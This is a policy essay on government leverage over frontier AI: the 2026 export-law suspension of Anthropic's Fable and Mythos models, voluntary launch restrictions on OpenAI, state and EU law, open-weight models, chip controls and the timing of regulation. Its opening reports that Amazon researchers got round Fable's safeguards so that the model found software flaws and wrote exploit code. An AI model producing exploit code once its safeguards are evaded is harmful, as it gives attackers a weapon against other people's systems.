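The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic is the clearest test so far of what a government can do to a frontier model already in use. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, got round some of Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code that exploited a flaw.

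Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the technique could help make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same attack code. Anthropic was judging its own product, but outsiders could repeat most of these tests because the other models were publicly available.

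On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its Mythos and Fable models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those it employed. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Two weeks later, Commerce let about 100 American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

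The government got a lot from Anthropic in those 18 days. The company added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and to provide computing power for their own tests. It might have agreed to some of this anyway, since it had been working with the government on testing for almost two years.

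Anthropic and the government both had reasons to settle quickly. Bove notes that Anthropic relied heavily on federal contracts and had recently filed for a share offering, which would be hard to sell if the government could turn off the company's products at any time. Rozenshtein points out that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

The suspension is weaker evidence about what a government could do to a model people depended on, because Fable had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed online. Even so, Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) describes companies scrambling for alternatives. Withdrawing a model that businesses had built their work around for a year, with no good substitute, would disrupt them far more.

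### Was using Fable an export?

Commerce relied on export law, which covers technology as well as goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

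Export rules are hard to apply to Fable because its users never receive the technology itself. The model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, stay on the servers, and users receive only answers to their questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this probably isn't a release of technology. The Commerce Department had decided in 2016 that merely potential access to technology doesn't count as a release, and it had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

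The Commerce Department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that computers run, even though programmers can also, with a lot of effort, work backwards from it to something like the source code.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds another weakness in the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence agencies in countries such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals from all countries. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* shows that officials kept to their theory when they relaxed the order, since they authorised deemed exports as well as ordinary ones for the approved organisations.

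Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, was more sympathetic to the government. An answer that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks might be controlled technology. That would justify blocking such answers, but a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which the two sides disputed. The House of Representatives had voted in January to extend export law to remote access, presumably because its members doubted that existing law was enough.

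Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it within hours, which is understandable because executives who break export law can go to prison. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the last restrictions a week later. A government with doubtful legal authority can therefore stop a product for a few weeks, but it would have to persuade a court to keep a model offline for years.

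Commerce has since given up a clearer source of authority. The Biden administration had created an export category for model weights, the part of a model that export law most plainly covers. The Trump administration never enforced the category and formally removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials can still send letters to individual companies.

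### Requests without orders

While Fable was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that this was the first time officials had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company didn't want to work this way in the long term. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) quotes the company's public statement that it was starting with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request.

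Commerce's testing centre then examined GPT-5.6, while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, about two weeks after the request. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official objected to any suggestion that the government had approved the launch: "No such permission is required or granted."

The official was right about the law. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains that President Trump's order of 2 June relies on voluntary cooperation and disclaims any power to license AI models. Companies may show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. OpenAI was already cooperating before the action against Anthropic, so fear can't fully explain its cooperation. But a company that has just seen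 Commerce shut down a competitor's product has good reason to take a voluntary request seriously.

Requests like this are quick and need no statute, but they depend on political support within one administration. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic, warned after the request to OpenAI that the country was departing from a pro-innovation strategy "at our peril." The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies can't plan for the framework until they see it. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

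### Laws in the states, Europe and China

Several American states have passed laws on frontier AI, while Congress has not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing serious risks and to report dangerous incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will soon begin approving and overseeing organisations that check AI for risks.

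The California and New York laws mainly give officials information. They don't let officials block a release, but officials need this information before they can use any stronger power well. In June, Commerce and Anthropic couldn't agree on what Amazon's researchers had found. An auditor that both sides trusted might have settled the disagreement in days.

California's law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so it would not cover an equally capable model that needed less computation. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. State AI laws may not last, since two members of the House have drafted a bill that would override them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

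The European Union has stronger powers on paper, because its AI Act gives the European Commission the kind of power that the US Commerce Department had to improvise. Since August 2025 the Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to document how the models work, and developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

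The EU planned to apply separate rules on sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months for most of these uses, largely because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. Regulators who act early often face this problem, and it has little to do with how much Europeans depended on AI.

Commerce's June order exposed a different weakness when Europeans lost Fable overnight because of a dispute between an American company and its own government. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for the EU to develop its own AI. If the Commission withdraws a model from sale, only Europeans lose it, whereas the United States can cut off users everywhere.

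China proposed its own export controls in October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models overseas but not foreigners who use Chinese models through websites or apps. The US Commerce Department had done almost the opposite in June, when it restricted the use of models that never left Anthropic's servers. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. China would exempt any technology that developers have already published.

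### Models that nobody can recall

That exemption reflects a practical limit. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download and copy. The developer can later publish a safer version, but can't make people switch to it or delete the old one. Anthropic dealt with Amazon's technique by adding a filter to a service it controlled, and it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can leave out such a filter, keep no records, and retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

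In Anthropic's tests after the suspension, Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same software flaws as Fable and wrote the same attack code. Moonshot has published the weights of its Kimi models, and Commerce cannot take back the copies. If the tests are right, suspending Fable did little to keep this ability from attackers. Restricting a model makes more sense if it can do something dangerous that no open-weight model can, because the restriction then limits access to that ability until an open-weight developer catches up.

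Governments therefore have most of their leverage over an open-weight model before its release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the American government planned to leave such models out of its voluntary testing. That may be reasonable for models well behind the frontier, but if a capable model is exempted by mistake, nobody can correct the mistake after release.

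Businesses can come to depend on these models too. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees complained that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models. They warned that removing the models later would take years (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). But they had a reason to emphasise the difficulty, because they wanted to bar the models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure.

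The warning can be true even though companies could replace Fable quickly. One company may need only days to switch to another model, but a government that wanted to remove Chinese models from the whole economy would have to find every copy, including those inside products that companies built by retraining the originals.

Open weights also protect users from sudden suspensions. Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy of Kimi on an American company's server. A European bank worried about another order like the one in June might reasonably prefer an open-weight model, even if it was less capable.

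Governments can still influence how people use open-weight models. The largest ones need several expensive chips to run, so many businesses use them through cloud companies, which governments can regulate. Regulating those companies won't stop a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group with its own hardware from running the models.

### Chips and data centres

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there is a physical bottleneck. This seems too strong, since control over the servers was enough to stop people using Fable in June. But chips are easier to control for long periods, because Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of them, and they can't be copied like software.

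The US Commerce Department has been tightening its limits on chip sales to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent American chips in data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a rule against this, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to sell advanced chips that they know will go to a data centre supplying a lot of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think buyers are more likely to divert them, though American companies there are mostly exempt.

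Morrison Foerster puts the limit at 12 million units on Commerce's scale of processing performance. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, scores about 15,800, so a data centre could offer these customers the equivalent of about 760 H100s before the rule applied. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips or more that developers use to train frontier models. Commerce attached the condition to the sale of the chips, which export law clearly covers, so this rule has a firmer legal basis than the department's order about Fable.

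Under the new rule, existing data centres above the limit also have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions." Commerce can't easily take back chips that a data centre in Malaysia has already bought, but its threat works because AI chips become outdated within a few years and the owner will soon want new ones. A nineteenth-century railway could use the same roadbed for decades, so its suppliers had much less power over it. However, each new restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy Chinese chips, so the United States may lose some of this leverage by using it.

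Local governments can influence where companies build data centres. In November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count. Voters opposed data centres in nearly all of the measures (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). When one town refuses a project, it usually moves to another, so the refusal gives the town very little leverage over AI. If enough towns refuse, companies will have to build more slowly, pay more or go abroad.

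Once the data centre is built, the company can't move it, so the town could raise taxes on it or set stricter noise limits without driving the company away. But the town may also come to need the tax revenue. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centres, gets more than a third of its general budget from taxes on them.

### Who is exposed by the spending?

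AI companies have committed to spending far more than they earn. In a November 2026 securities filing described by Fortune, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

These commitments make a company vulnerable to regulators much as sunk investment does. Suppose a company must pay $50 billion for computing this year and expects $70 billion in revenue. It would obey a safety rule that costs $5 billion and keep selling. But if officials delayed its newest model and revenue fell by $25 billion, it would have $45 billion to meet a $50 billion bill. The company would agree to quite expensive conditions to avoid that delay.

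An AI company, unlike a waterworks, has to keep buying chips and training new models to stay competitive. If investors expect harsh treatment, they will stop paying for the next model, and a government that wants its country to lead in AI may care about that as much as the companies do.

So much money is being spent on AI that governments may also hesitate to enforce a rule. If a leading AI company couldn't pay for its computing, chip makers, builders, cloud companies and lenders would all lose money. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) cites a McKinsey projection that the world will spend $5.2 trillion on AI data centres by 2030. It also says OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested the government might guarantee loans for computing, then softened the suggestion after people attacked it online.

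Brookings compares this idea with the Pacific Railway Act of 1862, under which the American government gave railway companies land and 30-year loans. In return, the government obtained low rates for its own freight and passengers, but not for farmers in towns with only one railway, who had to wait for the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887. Brookings concludes that any public money for AI infrastructure should come with a duty to give everyone access on fair terms.

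A government could attach safety conditions to the money in the same way, and companies would be most willing to accept them before they had the loan. After that, the government would have a financial interest in the company's survival. If it had guaranteed $100 billion of the company's debts, a rule that bankrupted the company could cost taxpayers up to that amount.

Share offerings by AI companies could make voters more likely to oppose regulation, as Samuel Insull's sales of utility shares to customers did in the 1920s. People whose pensions hold shares in AI companies may also object to rules that reduce profits, even if they never use the models.

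## What do these histories imply for the timing of frontier AI rules?

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders want a law on AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks they could pass one over the next few years, even if the White House is unenthusiastic. Democrats are getting conflicting advice about what to do first, and each side can find support in the history of older technologies.

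### Binding rules before the harm

The most detailed plan for early rules comes from the head of a company that they would bind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a five-part law, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes how each part would work. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess each model's risks when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and when they released it. Government testers or licensed private testers could block a model's release or stop its training. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, as bank examiners do in banks. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Officials could hold back a model if its safety and security had not kept up with its abilities.

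The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei (2026) had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress sped up sharply around the summer of 2026 and that safety work needs time to catch up.

Legislatures move slowly compared with AI, as Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out. The history of railway regulation suggests how long a weak law could go unfixed. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 but didn't let it set rates until 1906. If Congress passed a weak AI law in 2027 and took as long to fix it, the law would stay weak until 2046.

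Steamboat regulation is the best precedent for Amodei's plan. The early but vague law of 1838 had no measurable effect, while the pressure tests of 1852 made explosions much rarer. This suggests that the power to block dangerous models matters more than when the law passes.

Some critics think the plan is much too weak. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the waiting period in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted the 14-day version, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that it has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

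Waiting to use a new model slows a company's research only slightly, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is nearly as good. Suppose each new model makes the research 1.5 times as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so it loses 20 days. Over six generations of models it would lose 120 days, which is less than the year or two Amodei had hoped pacing might gain.

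The mathematician Olle Häggström wants companies to stop altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and compares the 14-day wait to slowing to 85.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, would also set a high bar for blocking a model. The model would have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Steamboats would have met that test, since the explosion of the *Moselle* killed 151 people. Leaded petrol probably wouldn't have met it in 1925, when the known victims were mostly refinery workers and scientists could not yet measure the harm to children. A threshold based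 on visible disasters therefore suits sudden accidents much better than harms that scientists can't yet measure.

### Paying off regulatory debt

Ramzanali and Lenhart want a broader law enforced by a new expert agency. Their term "regulatory debt" comes from "technical debt", which the programmer Ward Cunningham coined in 1992 to explain why his team kept rewriting its code. Shortcuts get a product out sooner, but each new feature built on them takes more work than the last, until the team has to stop and rebuild.

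Ramzanali and Lenhart think American technology policy needs to be rebuilt. AI companies train their models on data from the web and from data brokers, run them on cloud computers, and reach users through search engines, browsers and app stores. Congress never properly regulated these markets, so a law covering only a few frontier companies would leave out much of what those companies depend on. They propose a new agency to handle safety testing, competition and data protection.

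The long dispute over net neutrality supports part of this argument, because the FCC never had a statute suited to broadband. But the problem didn't clearly become harder to fix over time, since a short amendment could have settled the matter in 2019 as well as in 2010. The dispute is a good reason to write a statute suited to AI, but a weaker reason to write it quickly.

A purpose-built law can also go wrong. The airline law of 1938 gave an expert agency clear authority, so it carried no regulatory debt, but the agency used its powers to keep new airlines out for forty years.

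### Preparing instead of restricting

Other researchers expect governments to have more time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them, and they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Electricity took decades to reach most American homes.

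Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI follows a similar path, governments should focus on reducing uncertainty and building resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They say drastic limits designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to change slowly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so defences can't rely on keeping those models from people who would misuse them. They accept that slowing change can gain time, but they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

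Road safety is a good precedent for resilience. Driving became much safer before the United States had any federal standards for new cars, which shows how much a society can adapt to a dangerous machine without restricting who may build it. But more than a million Americans died on the roads in the meantime, so adapting slowly can do great harm.

Some resilience measures also have to come early. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is spreading through American critical infrastructure faster than safeguards are. A power company that keeps people who can run the grid without AI could cope with a sudden suspension like the one in June 2026. If it lets them go, it may need years to train replacements. A rule requiring such a backup would be useful whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, and energy and banking regulators could often adopt it without waiting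 for a new AI agency.

Resilience helps much less against harm that is permanent or unnoticed. Parents in the 1950s couldn't have prepared for the effects of leaded petrol, because they didn't know about them.

### Whose idea is the rule?

In September 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the alarm about AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he also suggested someone had orchestrated a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. If he is right about the major players' motives, the rules they ask for could lead to regulatory capture.

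The history of electricity gives Sacks's suspicion some support. After overhead wires killed several people in New York in the late 1880s, Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, said he would like to prohibit alternating current. He said that burying the wires would only move the deaths into manholes and buildings, but the city buried them anyway, and alternating current became the standard. The danger was real, but his remedy would have removed his competitors. Samuel Insull was more successful a decade later, when he asked for regulation and got exclusive territories with it.

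A company's support for a rule isn't enough to prove capture, though. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, critics would have to show that Amodei's November plan moves policy away from the public interest and towards what the industry wants. Amodei isn't asking for an exclusive territory, and his rules would exempt companies well behind the frontier. They would also burden Anthropic. Lotz quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading that day, which suggests investors weren't alarmed, but a single day's price is weak evidence about a law that doesn't exist yet.

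The testers' power to block models is a more plausible route to capture. Officials might get used to the leading companies' methods and take longer to approve a challenger's model. Limits on capability could also preserve the leaders' position by stopping anyone from overtaking them.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks has also asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down. They don't need it, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that carry on. The southern railways had the same problem with their track gauge and solved it by converting together. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

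AI companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break competition law. Congress banned the railways' pooling agreements in 1887 because customers would have paid higher rates. An agreement to slow AI is easier to justify only if outsiders can check that it reduces danger as well as competition.

Not everyone who distrusts Anthropic opposes regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first proposed slowing down. He questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Sacks has interests of his own. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that opposes corporate influence, describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments. Checking everyone's motives therefore won't settle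 which rules are good.

### A FINRA for AI

The fear of regulatory capture is most convincing when much of the industry likes a proposal. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested regulating AI through a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake.

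The best argument for such a body is that it could hire people who understand AI, pay them well and change its rules quickly. New York's fire insurers played a similar role for electricity. They published wiring standards in 1881, and insurers charged less to cover buildings that met them. The insurers had a strong reason to set good standards because they had to pay when a building burned down, whereas AI companies might prefer rules that are easy to meet.

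Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two critics of the proposal. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts self-regulation only as a small part of a wider system. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, finds little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even though a government agency supervises it. The group expects an AI version without such an agency to be even weaker.

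Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, four years before it let brokers form self-regulatory associations under the commission's supervision. If an AI self-regulatory body were founded before a public agency, there would be no experienced agency to correct it. The body might also give Congress an excuse to put off creating one. Temporary arrangements can last a long time; the FDA's draft policy on medical software stayed in place for 18 years.

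### Learning first

Many people who disagree about binding limits on AI agree that governments should have more information about it. Amodei's proposals for risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators would give officials more information even if no model were ever blocked. Narayanan and Kapoor also make reducing uncertainty a central aim of policy.

Railway history supports starting frontier AI regulation with reporting rules, since poor company accounts helped make Britain's 1844 powers over railways unusable. Such rules cost little relative to the importance of the decisions they improve, and officials can't recreate records that companies never kept.

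AI companies already share some information voluntarily. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators who have access similar to employees'. But social media companies also opened their data to researchers around 2017, then closed much of it. A legal right of access is most valuable if it is in place before a company has something it badly wants to hide.

Information does not give a regulator the power to act, however. By 1900, the Interstate Commerce Commission knew a great deal about rates but could do little about them. Tests also produce false alarms. Suppose 10 of the next 200 models are dangerous, and testers catch 8 of them but wrongly flag 19 of the 190 safe ones. They would miss 2 dangerous models, and 19 of the 27 they flagged would be safe. Permanently banning a flagged model would usually be a mistake, but holding it for a few weeks while the testers looked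 again could be well worthwhile.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Railways and power grids are imperfect guides to software. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. One lesson is that governments can control physical things more easily than information. AI depends on both, so it has to be compared with earlier technologies one feature at a time.

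Rapid progress in AI strengthens the case for giving an agency legal authority early, because Congress may need years to pass a law. Technical details written into that law, such as a computation threshold like California's, may soon be out of date, so the case for including them is weaker.

The possibility of an irreversible catastrophe is the strongest reason to act early. Congress, regulators and courts could still dismantle the American telephone monopoly after decades, but nobody can reverse a pandemic that began with an engineered virus. People disagree about how likely AI is to cause such a disaster and about whether a particular rule would prevent it. Advocates of early action sometimes overlook the second question.

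Software crosses borders easily, which makes national rules less effective whenever they are adopted. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption programs as munitions and restricted their export. PGP, an encryption program released in 1991, soon spread abroad anyway. Its supporters later printed the code in books, which they could legally export and scan back into computers. In 2000 the government relaxed most of the controls. Developers can share open-weight models just as freely, which strengthens the case for testing a dangerous model before its developer publishes the weights but weakens the case for national limits that other countries won't match.

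Companies replace AI models within months, whereas cars stay on the road for years and railway track for decades. A rule for new AI models could reach most users within a year, much faster than the federal car standards did, so a late start usually matters less for AI than for cars. The exceptions are open-weight models, which people can keep using indefinitely, and services that businesses have built their work around.

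**Companies that ask for limits.** White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that other major developers backed Amodei's call in September. Railway and electricity executives also asked for regulation, but mainly to escape competition or hostile local politicians, not because they feared losing control of their product. The AI companies' support makes an early law easier to pass, but it may not last. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its new shareholders may be less willing to give up revenue. Congress could use this support without letting the companies write the law.

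**International rivalry** is the strongest argument against one country slowing down alone. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Gould and Bostock estimate that the 60-day wait would cause a delay of about four months, which would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead if Chinese companies didn't slow down too. Reporting rules would cause much less delay.

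VandeHei (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, argues that rivalry is a reason to start negotiating with China now, because the United States is ahead and "may never have more leverage". He suggests nuclear arms control as a model. But American leverage over nuclear weapons was never greater than in 1946, when no other country had them. The United States proposed international control that year, and the Soviet Union rejected a deal that would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were in place. The main agreements came in the 1960s and 1970s, after both countries had large arsenals. A lead can make a rival less willing to sign, so starting talks early is sensible, but an early agreement is unlikely to be easy.

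### Different rules need different dates

Setting a single date for regulating AI makes little sense, because the differences above matter a lot for some rules and hardly matter for others.

| Type of rule | Closest precedents | When to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for catastrophic risks, with power to block a model | Boiler tests, reactor licences | Before release, and before training if the model could be dangerous inside the company |
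| Reports and access for outside evaluators | Railway accounts, toxic chemical reports | As soon as officials can check the information |
| Bans on exclusive deals, and rights to switch supplier | Telephone connections in 1913, Google's default payments | Before other businesses depend on the deals |
| Price limits | Railway charters, state electricity commissions | Only if competition fails |
| Break-ups | AT&T, electricity holding companies | After it becomes clear which parts can compete |
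| Protection from everyday consumer harm | Car safety standards, leaded petrol | As evidence appears, with independent research from the start |

Rules on catastrophic risk should come first because nobody can rely on undoing the harm afterwards. They can still be narrow and easy to relax, like the rules on recombinant DNA. An AI law could cover a few dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and let officials lift restrictions that prove unnecessary.

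Price rules can wait, because early ones can quickly become meaningless, as many of the price caps in American railway charters did. AI customers can still choose between several suppliers, and an early price rule might mostly discourage new suppliers. If one company later gained a monopoly, the Hepburn Act suggests that a government could still control its prices.

Competition rules are harder to time. The United States did break up AT&T very late, but keeping the independent telephone companies in business in 1913 would have been much easier. Barring the leading AI companies from exclusive contracts with phone makers, cloud suppliers and business customers would keep alternatives available without requiring officials to guess the best structure for the industry.

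Different kinds of consumer harm need different timetables for regulation. Officials can wait for evidence about a chatbot that gives poor shopping advice, because users will notice and complain. They shouldn't wait for companies to produce evidence about slow or hidden harm, such as an effect on children's development, because that approach turned out badly with leaded petrol.

This is a reason not to give one agency all its powers at once, though Ramzanali and Lenhart's proposal, read broadly, might suggest doing so. Congress could create the agency with strong powers over catastrophic risks and information, and require a further vote before it could control prices or decide which companies may enter the market. Congress would also need to keep the job of promoting AI separate from the job of regulating it, to avoid the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest.

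Congress must also decide how much to leave to the states. Lotz quotes Amodei as wanting federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. Companies would have to follow more than one set of rules, which could be expensive for small ones. But if states adopted similar rules at different dates, researchers could compare the results. Much of what economists know about early electricity regulation comes from comparing states that adopted it at different times.
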